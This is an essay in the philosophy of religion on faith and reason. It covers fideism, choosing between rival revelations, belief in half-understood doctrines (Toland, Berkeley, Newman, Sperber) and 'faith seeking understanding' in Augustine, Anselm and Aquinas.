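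The last reason is that certainty would destroy the passion that faith consists of. If a proof of God were available, people could accept it with indifference, as they accept a result in arithmetic. Climacus thinks that what matters in religion is how a person believes. He says that a man who prays to an idol with his whole heart has more truth than one who prays to the true God in a false spirit. This may be a wise remark about how to live, but it is less helpful for judging whether a particular doctrine is true, because a person can be passionate about a false one.

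Evans and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both deny that Kierkegaard was an irrationalist. In the *Postscript*, Climacus says that a believer cannot believe nonsense, because his understanding will recognise it as nonsense and stop him from believing it. He has to use his understanding to find out what is incomprehensible, and only then can he believe it against his understanding. So reason has a role in Kierkegaard's account, though a smaller one than Locke or Aquinas would have given it.

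### What the Catholic Church condemned

Louis Bautain, a priest who taught philosophy in Strasbourg, thought the German philosopher Immanuel Kant had shown that nobody can prove God's existence. He concluded that people have to start from revelation. His bishop objected, and after years of dispute Bautain signed six theses in 1840.

According to these theses, reason can prove with certainty that God exists. Faith comes after revelation, so nobody can properly use it to prove God's existence to an atheist. The miracles of Jesus have lost none of their force as proof for later generations, because the New Testament and Christian tradition preserve them. Nobody may ask an unbeliever to accept the resurrection of Jesus before giving him proofs. On such questions reason comes before faith and should lead people to it. Original sin has not left reason too weak to do so.

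The thesis about the atheist makes a good practical point, since someone who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept God's word as proof that God exists. The thesis about miracles and Kierkegaard's *Philosophical Fragments*, published four years later, both put later generations in the same position as the first witnesses, but for different reasons. The bishop held that the evidence was as good as ever, while Kierkegaard held that evidence had never made anyone a believer.

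The First Vatican Council adopted much of this as official teaching in 1870, in the constitution *Dei Filius*. The bishops taught that people can know God with certainty from created things by the natural light of reason. They also taught that God added outward signs to the inner help of the Holy Spirit so that faith would agree with reason, and they condemned the view that only inner experience or private inspiration should move people to believe. They defended the mysteries against rationalists and taught that faith is both free and a gift, and that arguments do not compel it.

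The council also taught that a believer who inquires carefully and piously can partly understand the mysteries, and the bishops called this understanding very fruitful. She gains it by comparing a mystery with things she knows naturally and by seeing how the mysteries connect with each other. Augustine, for example, had compared the Trinity to a single mind that remembers, understands and wills. A Christian can also see that the resurrection of Jesus fits with the promise that other people will rise. The fit between doctrines is some evidence that they are true, but theologians also worded them carefully so that they would fit together.

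Under the council's position, a Catholic who has studied every proof of God's existence and found them all unconvincing must still accept, on the council's authority, that people can know God by reason. The bishops did not say which proof works. The position is not contradictory, and she may simply be bad at judging proofs, but it oddly requires her to take the power of reason on faith.

In the encyclical *Fides et Ratio* (1998), Pope John Paul II warned that fideism was coming back. He thought one form of it was treating the Bible as the only standard of truth. He argued that faith without reason falls back on feeling and experience, can then no longer claim to be for everybody, and may shrink into myth or superstition. This seems a fair description of the danger, because people who do not share a feeling can do little with it, but they can at least examine an argument.

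### Religion as its own language-game

In the twentieth century some philosophers separated religion from evidence for a different reason, based on how language works. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) taught that words get their meaning from the way people use them, and he called the various activities of using words "language-games". Some of his followers argued that religious words have their own uses and should not be judged by the rules of science. On this view, a man who tests prayer as he would test a weedkiller is applying the rules of one activity to another.

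The Canadian philosopher Kai Nielsen named this position "Wittgensteinian fideism" in the journal *Philosophy* in 1967. He took it to mean that only insiders can understand a religion and that nobody can criticise it as a whole. He thought it was false and suspected that Wittgenstein would have disowned it. He pointed out that people once had settled ways of talking seriously about witches and fairies, but that others reflected on how people tell whether such things exist and rightly stopped believing in them. He concluded that a whole way of talking can be mistaken. Nielsen also denied that believers have a separate religious language, since they talk about God in English or French like everyone else.

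The Welsh philosopher D. Z. Phillips, whom critics often accuse of this kind of fideism, replied that he had never cut religion off from the rest of life or put it beyond criticism. He said he only disagreed with his critics about what form the connection and the criticism must take. For Phillips, prayers get their sense from things like birth, death and gratitude, but these are not evidence for a theory about God. He also thought that religious practices could be confused. A boxer who crosses himself before a fight because he thinks it will help him win is being superstitious, and people can test his belief, but if he is dedicating his performance to God, there is no such belief to test.

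Phillips's reply works well for the boxer and for prayers of thanks. It works less well for the resurrection of the dead, since most Christians who say that the dead will rise mean that this will actually happen. Wittgensteinians can describe how people use such a sentence, but that doesn't settle whether it is true, which is what someone thinking of relying on a revelation most needs to know.

### Choosing between revelations

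A woman brought up without religion might meet a Christian, a Muslim and a follower of a prophet who appeared last year. Each says that God gave him his faith and that no argument could have done so. If she may not use reason to compare them, she has no better way to choose than tossing a coin. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie accused Kierkegaard of recommending "a sort of intellectual Russian roulette".

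Kierkegaard's defenders reply that his leap looks arbitrary only from outside. They say believers already have their faith, rather than choosing it from a range of religions, and need not be embarrassed that it did not come from neutral premises. This may comfort the Christian, but the other two can give the same defence. The rule against believing nonsense would exclude few prophets, since few teach anything like the claim that some circles are square. Climacus also cannot easily use the rule against anyone, since he says that his own paradox offends the understanding.

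Pascal has a better answer, because he thinks that people should use reason before they submit and that Christianity has the best evidence. But his most famous argument for belief, the Wager, does not give this answer. In it he supposes that reason cannot decide whether God exists, and that people still have to live one way or the other. Believers gain infinite happiness if God exists and lose something finite at most if he does not. A bet is worth its prize multiplied by the chance of winning, so any chance of an infinite prize is worth more than any finite prize.

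But this makes all chances of heaven equally good. Suppose the woman thinks that Christianity has a 20 per cent chance of being true and the new prophet a 0.1 per cent chance, and that both promise infinite happiness. A fifth of infinity is infinite, and so is a thousandth of it, so the Wager does not favour the more likely religion. The philosopher Jeff Jordan accepts this but argues that the Wager still shows that having some religion is a better bet than having none. Joshua Golding treats the reward as finite, though far better than any worldly good. If it is worth a million units, Christianity is worth 200,000 to her and the new prophet 1,000. But then her choice depends on the 20 per cent and the 0.1 per cent, which she can get only by weighing evidence.

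In "The Will to Believe" (1896), the American philosopher William James argued for less than Pascal did. He held that people may believe without sufficient evidence when the evidence cannot settle a question, both answers are real possibilities for them, they cannot avoid choosing, and a great deal depends on the choice. Someone who refuses to trust a stranger until she has proof of his goodwill may never make a friend, and someone who waits for proof of God may lose a good that only believers can have. James thought that such a person avoids the risk of believing something false by accepting the risk of missing a truth.

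This is a permission, and it covers rival believers equally. A man in Cairo may be entitled to Islam and a woman in Dublin to Catholicism, because those are the real possibilities where they live. James was happy with that result and wanted people to tolerate each other's choices. Bishop adds that nobody may commit to a faith out of bad motives or to one with immoral content. That would rule out a revelation that commanded cruelty. It also means judging the revelation by standards outside it, as Locke did when he said that no messenger from God could contradict morality.

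The British philosopher Duncan Pritchard defends religious believers by comparing them with everybody else. He starts from Wittgenstein's claim, in his last notes, that people can doubt some things only because they hold others fixed, as a door needs hinges. Someone who checks a bank statement for mistakes assumes, without proof, that the world did not begin five minutes ago. Pritchard argues that all rational belief depends on commitments like this, and that religious people have a few more of them, so the lack of grounds for basic commitments is not a special fault of religion.

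He may well be right. But people of every religion share the commitment about the last five minutes, and nobody could check a bank statement without it. Many people reject the commitment that God is three persons and manage perfectly well. On Pritchard's account, a Christian and a Muslim could both be reasonable although at least one of them is wrong. To find out which, they would have to start from things they both accept, such as how historians test an old document.

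## What does a person believe when the words are not understood?

A Christian and a Muslim can compare their revelations only if each knows what he believes. With mysteries, this is doubtful. A woman who has recited "one God in three persons" every Sunday since childhood may have no idea what "person" means in that phrase. If so, she may be reciting it only out of habit, without expressing any belief about God.

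### Toland's Blictri

In *Christianity Not Mysterious* (1696), the Irish writer John Toland argued that nobody can believe what they do not understand. He started from a view close to Locke's, that all reasoning consists of comparing ideas, so words with no idea behind them give the mind nothing to accept or reject. Toland thought that such words could not guide a person's actions, just as a prayer in an unknown language could not make someone devout.

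Toland's best-known example is "Blictri", a nonsense word that ancient philosophers had used for a sound without a meaning. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Toland, John (1670–1722)*, he asks whether a man could think himself wiser than his neighbours for being infallibly sure that something called a Blictri existed, without knowing what it was. The man in the example is already perfectly certain, so a better witness or more miracles would not help him.

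Toland accepted that God tells people things they could not have found out, such as how the world began. But he thought they must understand these things as well as they understand anything else. If an honest man told him about a cane without two ends, he could not believe it, because the words contradict the idea of a cane. He could believe him if the man said that a staff had sprouted branches after someone left it in the earth. He added that revelation gives people no new faculties, so God would waste his words by speaking unintelligibly.

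Toland answered the obvious objection, that people don't fully understand anything, by arguing that an incomplete idea is enough. He said the table he was writing on was not a mystery just because he could not count its parts.

This answer helps Toland's opponents, because the woman in church also has an incomplete idea. She knows that the doctrine is about God, that it excludes three gods, and that the Son became a man and the Father did not. Toland's man knows nothing like this about Blictris. Her idea of the Trinity is still worse than Toland's idea of his table, because he knew that the uncounted parts were smaller pieces of wood, while she does not know what sort of thing a divine person is.

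According to Marsh's Library in Dublin, the public hangman burned copies of the book outside the Irish parliament.

### Berkeley on grace and force

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley, later an Anglican bishop, answered this theory of words in *Alciphron* (1732), a set of dialogues between Christians and freethinkers. In the seventh, the freethinker Alciphron argues that words make sense only if they suggest ideas. He then considers "grace", the help that Christians believe God gives people to live well. He can find no idea that the word suggests, and concludes that nobody can have faith in grace.

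The Christian Euphranor replies that words have other uses. Card players use counters that stand for money without picturing the money each time they move one. They need to know what the counters are worth only when they settle up.

Players can exchange their counters for coins at the end, so Euphranor adds an example where there seems to be nothing to exchange. He asks Alciphron to think of force while leaving out the moving body, its speed, and every effect that anyone can see or measure. Alciphron is left with no idea of force. Yet people who study mechanics know useful truths about it. Suppose one push would carry a boat three metres east in a second, and another would carry it four metres north. Together they would carry it five metres along the diagonal in the same second. Engineers use such rules to build working machines, and no freethinker rejects mechanics because he cannot picture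 force.

Euphranor thinks grace can have meaning in the same way. A man who believes in it may pray for help, give up bad habits, and take less credit for his good ones. Likewise, a Christian with no clear idea of "person" or "substance" can love and thank God as the one who made, saved and sanctifies him.

Berkeley also mentions the square root of a negative number. No ordinary number multiplied by itself gives −1, but algebraists had been using √−1 since the sixteenth century. One of them, Rafael Bombelli, studied the equation x³ = 15x + 4. The standard formula gives the answer as the sum of the cube roots of 2 + √−121 and 2 − √−121. Bombelli found that these cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. When he added them, the √−1 terms cancelled and left 4, which is correct because 4³ and 15 × 4 + 4 both equal 64.

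These examples refute the rule that a word needs its own idea. They give less support to belief in grace, because anyone can check their results by seeing where the boat is or putting 4 back into the equation. A sceptic can say that religious upbringing, hope, fear and habit explain everything that Christians attribute to grace. Euphranor has shown that the word "grace" can be meaningful, but not that it refers to anything.

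Conduct alone also does not settle what a person believes. Someone who thought that the Father, Son and Spirit were three gods who never disagreed might pray and behave exactly as an orthodox Christian does. But only that person would conclude that there are three gods. So Berkeley's account works best if a word gets its meaning from the conclusions people draw with it as well as from how they live.

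### Newman's child and the lucern

John Henry Newman, an Anglican priest who became a Catholic in 1845, examined what it takes to believe a statement. In *Assent considered as Apprehensive*, a chapter of his *Grammar of Assent* (1870), a child asks what lucern is. Lucern is the fodder plant Americans call alfalfa. If someone answers that it is "medicago sativa, of the class Diadelphia and order Decandria", the child can learn the words but only repeats them like a parrot.

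If someone instead tells the child that lucern is food for cattle, and shows him cows grazing, he can believe the statement itself. He has never knowingly seen lucern, but he understands what he has been told about it. Newman thinks this is enough. A statement is meant to inform people about its subject, so they have to understand that information, but they don't need to know anything else about the subject.

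Third, the child can believe that the statement "lucern is medicago sativa" is *true*, because he knows what "true" means, even though he cannot believe that lucern is medicago sativa. Newman compares this to a child who takes his mother's word that a line of Shakespeare she has taught him has a beautiful meaning he will understand one day.

Newman's opponents disliked the claim about the subject of a statement, and the evangelical preacher John Nelson Darby called it "childishly fallacious" in *Remarks on an "Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent"*. But the child does learn that there is a plant called lucern and that cows eat it. By Newman's rule, Toland's man believes something too, because he understands "exists". Toland could accept this and say that what the man believes is hardly worth knowing.

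Newman adds that the child's belief in his mother is stronger than his belief about lucern. He holds both without reserve, but he would say he was ready to die defending her truthfulness, and would hardly say that about lucern. This helps explain how a person can firmly believe a doctrine she barely understands. Her firm belief may really be in God or the Church, and that firmness extends to the doctrine.

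The child's trust in his mother does not protect him from her mistakes. If she had misremembered the name and said "medicago lupulina", which is a different plant, he would have believed her just as firmly. He would have noticed at once if she had said that lucern was food for spoons, because he knows what food and spoons are.

Newman used a similar distinction for the Trinity in a later chapter. He broke the doctrine into short statements, such as that the Father is God, that the Son is God, and that the Father is not the Son. He thought a believer could take in each statement vividly, which he called real assent, but could believe them all together only as an abstraction, which he called notional assent. A lecturer in the Gifford Archives explains that notional assent can still be perfectly sincere.

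This is a good description of how many Christians believe, but it doesn't resolve the hardest part. The apparent contradiction comes from combining the statements, and she holds their combination only as an abstraction.

### Believing what the Church believes

Newman's child at least knows the words his mother vouches for, but a person with implicit faith may believe doctrines without ever having heard them.

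In *The act of faith*, part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas explains why some people may believe in this way. He thinks revelation passes from higher angels to lower ones, then to human beings, and from learned people to simple ones. Teachers therefore have to know more of the faith explicitly than their pupils do. He quotes a verse from Job in which oxen plough while asses feed beside them. Pope Gregory the Great had taken the oxen to be the learned and the asses to be the simple, who should stay close to the learned.

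Aquinas raises the objection that the learned can be wrong. He answers that simple people rely on the learned only as far as the learned keep to God's teaching. A teacher who goes astray does not harm the faith of simple people who think he is right, unless they cling obstinately to his error against the whole Church.

Aquinas's answer makes sense if the simple believer's main belief is that whatever God has taught is true. Suppose a traveller trusts the printed railway timetable, and a clerk misreads it to her. She now has a false belief about her train, but her trust in the timetable was not a mistake, and she will change her mind when she sees the page. She may still miss the train. Likewise, Aquinas's answer shows that the simple are not to blame, which was his concern here, but they may go on believing something false.

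Aquinas held that since the coming of Christ, everyone has had to believe explicitly in the Incarnation and the Trinity, difficult as these doctrines are. Simple people could leave some things to others, including minor facts that anybody can understand, such as the number of Abraham's sons. Before Christ, he thought, the learned among God's people had believed in both mysteries explicitly, while the simple believed under the "veil" of sacrifices that they knew had something to do with Christ's coming.

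He sorted doctrines by how much people's salvation depends on them, not by how hard they are to understand. Explicit faith does not require much understanding. A peasant who believes that God is Father, Son and Holy Spirit has explicit faith in the Trinity, though he could not explain it any better than Newman's child could explain the class Diadelphia.

### Calvin's attack

The Protestant reformer John Calvin thought that implicit faith was really ignorance. "Is it faith to understand nothing," he asks in *Of Faith*, a chapter of his *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, and merely to submit to the Church? He held that faith is knowledge, that people are saved when they know God is merciful to them through Christ, and that the Church cannot have this knowledge for them.

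Protestants of the time told a story about a charcoal burner who, when asked what he believed, said he believed what the Church believed. When asked what the Church believed, he said it believed what he did. He would have given the same answers if the Church had taught that there were four persons in God.

Calvin warned that ignorant people accept even monstrous errors "as oracles" if these come in the name of the Church. Their defenders reply that such people believe nothing definite, since they hold each doctrine only on condition that it is the Church's faith. Calvin found this excuse absurd. The excuse has an awkward consequence, because a condition that protects people from believing errors would also keep them from believing truths in any definite way.

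Yet Calvin admitted that much of anyone's faith is implicit, since everyone who reads the Bible finds passages he cannot understand. He advised readers to suspend judgement about these and stay united with the Church. He also said that the disciples had a true but implicit faith before the resurrection. They trusted Christ as their teacher, yet when the women told them that his tomb was empty, they thought it was a dream. But Calvin could not accept people who were content to stay ignorant. He called a willingness to learn a preparation for faith, and thought that God kindly honours it with the name of faith.

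*John Calvin on Implicit Faith* (2011), an article on the Catholic website Called to Communion, argues that Calvin ended up with a doctrine of implicit faith himself. According to the article, he came to hold that lay people could grasp only the barest essentials and had to submit to their ministers on everything else. His advice about obscure passages gives this some support. But suspending judgement about a doctrine is different from believing it on the Church's word, just as a juror who lets the majority decide, without forming a view, has not come to believe that the defendant is guilty.

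The Catholic answer to Calvin is that he attacked a view the Church does not hold. According to a summary of doctrine from the Catholic Treasury Network, faith is not acceptance of "truth in bulk", because it is explicit about the essential articles. Pohle and Preuss likewise teach in their Catholic manual, *Grace — Actual and Habitual*, that nobody becomes right with God without some explicit faith. The charcoal burner's faith would therefore have fallen short by Catholic standards too, and certainly by Aquinas's.

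This answers Calvin's charge against the doctrine, but not his charge that priests left people in ignorance, which depends on what priests taught in sixteenth-century villages. Both sides agreed that everyone should know the essentials and that people must take some things on trust. They disagreed mainly about whether a person who trusts the Church on a point she has never thought about already believes it. Muslim scholars had argued over a similar question about *taqlid*.

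### Sperber and the dragon

In August 1969, in Dorze, southern Ethiopia, an old man called Filate asked the French anthropologist Dan Sperber to kill a dragon. Filate said it was golden all over, with a heart of gold and a horn on the back of its neck, and lived about two days' walk away. Sperber liked and respected Filate, who was sober and not senile, and wondered how such a man could believe this.

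Sperber's "Apparently Irrational Beliefs" (1982), which he later revised for *On Anthropological Knowledge*, distinguishes two ways to hold an idea. Most people hold it as a plain fact that cows eat grass. But they can also hold an idea indirectly, by believing something *about* it, such as that wise people taught it to them, or that it is true on its proper interpretation. Newman's child holds "medicago sativa" in this second way.

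Sperber also says that people can believe ideas they only half understand. His example is Bob, who hears on the news that "stagflation" has become the main problem of Western economies and believes it, though he isn't sure what stagflation is. Unlike a parrot, Bob can conclude that Western economies have a new and serious problem. Sperber compares Bob's idea to an address without a house number, which a postman can use to find the street but not to deliver the letter.

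Perhaps Bob believes only that the problem is either one thing or another. Suppose he thinks "stagflation" means either a stagnant kind of inflation or inflation combined with a stagnant economy. Then it turns out that the main problem is the first, but the journalist meant the second. If Bob had believed "one or the other", he would have been right. But Sperber thinks Bob would feel he had been wrong, because he had believed what the journalist said. So the content of a half-understood belief depends partly on what someone else meant.

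Sperber thinks it is never rational to hold an idea one does not fully understand as a plain fact, because people cannot work out everything that follows from it and so cannot check it against the rest of what they know. But it can be rational to believe that the idea is true on its proper interpretation, if there is good evidence that its source is reliable. He calls this a strong commitment to a very weak claim, because the more things the words might mean, the less a person claims by calling them true. He mentions Catholic mysteries as an unusually clear case, since Catholics themselves say that the full meaning is beyond human grasp.

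He allows that a half-understood idea may have no proper interpretation, because the speaker may not have understood it either. Students who hear a baffling slogan from a clever teacher may decide it is profound, even if the teacher has no definite meaning in mind. Christians can reply that God understands the Trinity even if no human does, but then their belief has definite content only if God really is its source. If bishops made up the doctrine without quite knowing what they meant, it may have no particular meaning.

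Sperber goes further and says that people have sufficient grounds for a half-understood belief if everyone in their group seems to hold it. This is too generous, because members who believe it on each other's word are not independent witnesses.

In a later exchange, *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, Sperber compares a child who hears about negative numbers with one who hears that God is everywhere. Each at first accepts a puzzling idea from a trusted adult. With enough exercises, the first child comes to find negative numbers quite ordinary, but nothing that happens to the second child will settle what "everywhere" means. This is a problem for Aquinas's comparison of the believer to a student, unless the lessons continue after death, as Aquinas thought they would.

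The anthropologist Maurice Bloch replied that nearly all beliefs are half understood. He compared putting compost on his cabbages, without knowing how it works, to pouring a little rum on the ground before drinking to honour one's ancestors. If the cabbages fail or the person who pours the rum falls ill, each asks an expert and only half understands the explanation. Sperber answered that people could not survive unless they understood most of their everyday beliefs well enough to use them.

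Both are partly right. Bloch shows that people can act on a belief without knowing why it is true. But he knows what it means for compost to work, which is that the cabbages grow better, and he can test this by leaving it off one row. It is much less clear what would count as pleasing the ancestors, apart from the good health that pleasing them is supposed to explain.

### What each degree of understanding allows

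Understanding comes in degrees, and even the lowest is useful. Suppose the skipper of a small motorboat falls ill and, before passing out, tells his only passenger, "The impeller has gone." The impeller is a small rubber wheel that pumps cooling water through the engine. The passenger might be in any of the following positions.

| Her understanding | What she believes | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
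| She remembers only the sounds | Nothing about the boat | Repeat them over the radio to a mechanic |
| She trusts the skipper but does not know the word | That what he said is true | Contradict anyone who denies it, and combine it with other statements she trusts |
| She knows that an impeller is some part of an engine | That something is wrong with the engine | Leave the engine off and call for a tow |
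| She knows what an impeller is | That the wheel has broken | Look for it, and find out if he was wrong |
| She also knows why impellers break | That it broke because the pump ran dry | Fit a new one and stop it happening again |

The second position still lets her draw useful conclusions. If the manual says that an engine overheats when the impeller has gone, she can conclude that the engine will overheat, and she understands that conclusion even though "impeller" means nothing to her. A Christian can reason in the same way from the doctrine that the Son is "of one substance" with the Father. She may have no idea what a divine substance is, but if her catechism says that anyone of one substance with the Father deserves the same worship, she can conclude that she should worship the Son as she worships the Father.

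On the Catholic account, Christians can reach something like the third position with the Trinity, since the First Vatican Council said in 1870 that believers can partly understand the mysteries. It is doubtful that they can reach the fourth, which requires knowing what it is for God to be three persons as well as which descriptions to reject. Nobody reaches the fifth in this life, on the same account.

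The second position is safe as long as she adds nothing of her own. In the third, she has started to fill in the meaning herself and may get it wrong. If she confuses "impeller" with "propeller", she may think that the boat has only lost its means of moving, and ruin the engine by running it to charge the battery. A Christian who takes "person" in its everyday sense will conclude that the Father, the Son and the Spirit have three separate wills, as any three people do, but orthodox theologians say that God has one. She could not have learned this from the word "person", so she needs someone to tell her both the doctrine and which conclusions to draw from it.

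## What is left for the mind to do once it has the answer?

The passenger on the motorboat can believe the skipper and call for a tow without learning what an impeller is. If she is curious, she can also find out what it does and why it broke, though this won't make his statement any truer. Many theologians have thought that believers should be curious about revealed truths in the same way. They call this "faith seeking understanding", a phrase from Anselm, the eleventh-century monk who became archbishop of Canterbury. Centuries earlier, Augustine defended the idea against a correspondent who thought faith was enough.

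### Augustine's advice to Consentius

Around 410, a Christian named Consentius asked Augustine to correct what he had written about the Trinity. In *Letter 119*, Consentius says he has firmly decided that people should receive divine truth by faith more than by reason. If they had to find it by argument, he thinks, only philosophers and orators would reach eternal happiness.

In Letter 120, Augustine agreed that belief should come first, but he pointed out that people decide this by reasoning. According to UC Davis' *Instructor's Notes* on the letter, he thought a slight reason was enough to begin with. In the same way, a chess beginner may not yet see why her teacher tells her not to bring her queen out early, but she can see that her teacher wins, and that is a reason to follow the advice until she understands it. Augustine added that God would not have given people reason, which makes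 them superior to other animals, if he had wanted them not to use it.

Augustine tells Consentius to "love understanding greatly". In his view, a man who understands what he once only believed is better off than one who still wants to understand it, and a man who doesn't even want to has missed what faith is for. This answers the worry about philosophers and orators, because he treats understanding as something to love and not as a condition for being saved. The German edition of the letter, *An Consentius*, describes its purpose as strengthening hope and love and preparing people to see God in the next life.

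Augustine also has a practical reason for thinking about what one already believes. He warns Consentius against picturing the three persons of the Trinity as three huge living bodies, each in its own place. People who refuse to think about a doctrine usually picture it somehow anyway, and they are less likely to notice if the picture is wrong.

### Believing in order to understand

Anselm first titled his best-known work, *The Proslogium*, *Faith Seeking Understanding*. In it he writes that he believes "in order to understand", rather than trying to understand so that he may believe, and that he would not understand unless he believed. He had in mind an old Latin version of a verse in Isaiah, "unless you believe, you will not understand", which Augustine had also quoted. Most modern translators think the verse warns that people without faith will not stand firm, so it gives Anselm little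 support.

In most subjects people can understand an idea without believing it. A historian can explain why the Aztecs thought the sun needed human blood. In a later work Anselm explained that people who do not believe will not have the experience, and that without the experience they will not understand. This is plausible for prayer or forgiveness, as it is for swimming, but less so for arguments. Anselm seems to have agreed, because after setting out a proof that God exists, he thanks God that he now understands what he used to believe, so clearly that he could not fail to understand it even if he stopped wanting to believe it.

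Anselm wrote *Cur Deus Homo* ("Why God Became Man") as a conversation with a monk called Boso. He says that people kept asking him to write down his arguments so that they could be "gladdened by understanding" what they believed and answer anyone who asked about it, not so that they could reach faith by reason. Anselm makes Boso stricter, having him call it "a neglect" for people who are firm in the faith not to try to understand it, although Boso adds that he would go on believing if he understood nothing.

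Anselm also set a limit. In chapter 64 of the *Monologion*, an earlier book, he says that someone investigating an incomprehensible thing should be content to be certain that it is so, even if he cannot see how. Anselm wrote the *Monologion* without appealing to the Bible, and he thought reasoning alone had shown him that a Father, a Son and a Spirit are one God, though he could not see how. Aquinas held that without revelation nobody could even know that God is a Trinity.

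### Why God became man

*Cur Deus Homo* shows what seeking understanding involved in practice. Anselm and Boso already believe that God became a man and died to save people, and they want to know why. In the preface, Anselm says he will proceed "leaving Christ out of view", as if nobody had ever heard of him, and will answer unbelievers who think Christianity is contrary to reason.

In *Cur Deus Homo*, Anselm says it was fitting for a man's obedience to repair the harm done by a man's disobedience. Boso, his partner in the dialogue, replies that unbelievers will think he is painting on a cloud. They want a firmer basis, so Boso asks for something harder, proof that God had to do it this way.

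Anselm starts from the claims that God made human beings to be happy with him for ever, that they owe him obedience, and that to sin is to withhold it. Just as a thief has to return what he took and also make up for the insult, sinners owe God something beyond the obedience they already owed. Anselm calls this extra compensation satisfaction.

Anselm then argues that God cannot simply cancel the debt. If he did, he would treat the guilty and the innocent alike and leave his kingdom in disorder, so there must be either satisfaction or punishment. But if God punished everyone, people would never reach the happiness he made them for, and Anselm thinks God does not abandon what he has begun.

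Anselm next considers whether people can pay the debt. Boso offers repentance, fasting and obedience, but Anselm replies that Boso would owe God all of these even if he had never sinned. To show that the debt is also larger than Boso thinks, Anselm asks him to imagine that God has forbidden him to look in a certain direction, and that someone tells him the whole world will perish unless he looks. Boso admits that he ought not to look. Anselm infers that even one disobedient glance outweighs the world, so the payment has to be worth more than everything that is not God.

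Anselm argues that only God could make full amends for human sin, but only a human being owes them. He concludes that someone who is both God and human must make them.

This person needs to give something he does not already owe. Anselm believes that human beings die because of sin, so a sinless man would not owe God his death. If he gave up his life freely, the gift would outweigh all sins and deserve a reward. As God he already has everything, so he would pass the reward on to other people.

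Boso now has an explanation he can use on other questions. Near the end of the book, Anselm considers whether the fallen angels could be saved. By the same reasoning, they would need someone who was both God and angel. But human beings are one family, so one of them can make amends for the rest, while each angel was created separately. The angels also fell without being tempted, so Anselm thinks they would have to rise without help. He concludes that they cannot be saved. Someone who had only memorized that God became man could not have worked this out.

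### How good is the explanation?

Boso himself raises the most natural objection, that it would be odd if God could not forgive when he tells people to forgive those who wrong them. Anselm answers that people must leave vengeance to God because it belongs to him alone. This explains why God may punish but not why he must. The example of the forbidden glance is also less convincing than Boso thinks, because many readers will conclude that God would want them to look if the world were about to end.

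A more general problem is that Anselm knew the answer before he started. This doesn't matter for strict proofs. A mathematician who has learned that a theorem is true can work backwards to a proof, and others can check each line however she found it. But several of Anselm's steps are judgements about what would be proper for God, and people tend to accept a step more readily if it leads to the conclusion they want.

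The history of the doctrine gives some evidence of this. Many theologians before Anselm thought that sinners had come under the devil's power and that Christ's death freed them. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa compared Christ's human body to bait on a hook, which the devil swallowed along with the divinity hidden inside it. Anselm denied that the devil had any right over people that God needed to respect. Intelligent Christians started from the same conclusion and gave incompatible reasons for it, so at least one of their explanations must be wrong.

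In the Latin text, Anselm tells Boso that he will not so much show him the answer as look for it with him. If he says something that no higher authority confirms, he wants people to accept it only as his present opinion, even if he seems to have proved it. He adds that however much anyone says on the subject, deeper reasons will stay hidden.

### What had to happen and what was fitting

In the third part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asks whether God had to become man to restore the human race. He distinguishes two senses of "necessary". Food is necessary for staying alive because nobody can live without it. A horse is necessary for a journey only because it makes the journey better and more convenient. Aquinas thinks the Incarnation was necessary in the second sense. God is all-powerful and could have restored people in many other ways, but no other way would have suited them so well.

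Aquinas kept much of Anselm's reasoning. He agreed that no mere man could have made full satisfaction for the whole human race, but he denied that God had to demand it. A judge cannot let off a man who has robbed somebody else, because the judge would wrong the victim. God has no superior, and the offence is against him, so he wrongs nobody by forgiving it freely. This seems a good reply to Anselm, and it takes away the necessity that Boso wanted the argument to rest on.

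Aquinas may offer a better kind of understanding than Anselm, even if it seems like less. Suppose a woman gives her brother a bicycle because he has just moved to a flat town and hates buses. He can understand why she chose it without thinking she had no alternative. If he tried to prove that she could not have given him anything else, he would have misunderstood what a gift is. Christians think God saved people freely, so the right kind of explanation is one that shows why it was a good thing to do.

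Explanations like this are too easy to find. One reason Anselm gives for why the Son, rather than the Father, became a man is that otherwise there would have been two grandsons in the Trinity. The Father would have been the grandson of Mary's parents, and the Son, as the Father's son, would have been Mary's grandson. If Christians had always believed that the Father became man, somebody would surely have found an equally neat reason for that.

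In his discussion of the Trinity, Aquinas says that some arguments prove their conclusion, while others only show that the facts fit a conclusion people have already adopted. His example of the weaker kind is the astronomy of his time, which explained the movements of the planets by supposing that they travelled on circles whose centres moved on other circles. Aquinas remarks that explaining the movements does not prove the theory, because some other theory might explain them too. In 1609 Johannes Kepler published one, in which planets move in ellipses.

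### Certain but empty

Teachers at the University of Paris held disputations called quodlibets, where people could ask questions on any subject. At one of them, in about 1271, Aquinas was asked whether a master should settle theological questions by authority or by reason. He answered that this depends on the purpose of the discussion. If the aim is to remove doubt about whether something is so, the master should quote authorities that his opponent accepts. With Jews that means the Old Testament, and with people who accept no scripture he has to use natural reason.

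A master teaching students has a different aim, which is to lead them to understand a doctrine they already believe. He therefore has to give reasons that get to the root of the matter and show how the doctrine is true. If he settles the question only by citing authorities, Aquinas says, the student will be certain that the doctrine is true but will gain no understanding and go away empty.

This is perhaps surprising from Aquinas, who thought that faith rests on God's authority. But his point is that authority cannot give the students the explanation they came for, not that it is a bad reason to believe. They are like patients who ask how a medicine works and hear only that the doctor recommends it.

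A master can offer only weak reasons for the mysteries. In chapter 8 of the first book of *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas says that created things bear some faint likeness to God, so people can find comparisons that make a mystery more plausible, such as Augustine's comparison of the Trinity to a single mind. He thinks it useful for people to practise on such arguments, "however weak", because even a slight view of the highest things gives great joy. In the next chapter he advises against using them on opponents, who might conclude that Christians believe the doctrine because of such poor reasons.

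In *On the Manifestation of the Divine Knowledge*, a translation of part of his early commentary on Boethius, Aquinas lists three ways people can go wrong when they inquire into divine truths. They may try to understand God completely. They may put reason before faith and refuse to believe anything that reason cannot find. Or they may go beyond their own ability, which varies from person to person.

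Aquinas also considers an objection based on Gregory the Great's remark that faith earns no merit when human reason supplies the proof. If that is right, every good argument reduces the merit of a believer's faith. Aquinas accepts this for strict proofs, because they force the mind to agree. But an argument from comparisons leaves the believer free, so it does not reduce merit. On this view, the weakness of the arguments for the Trinity is almost an advantage. That conclusion suits Aquinas's position, though it follows from his account of faith as a choice.

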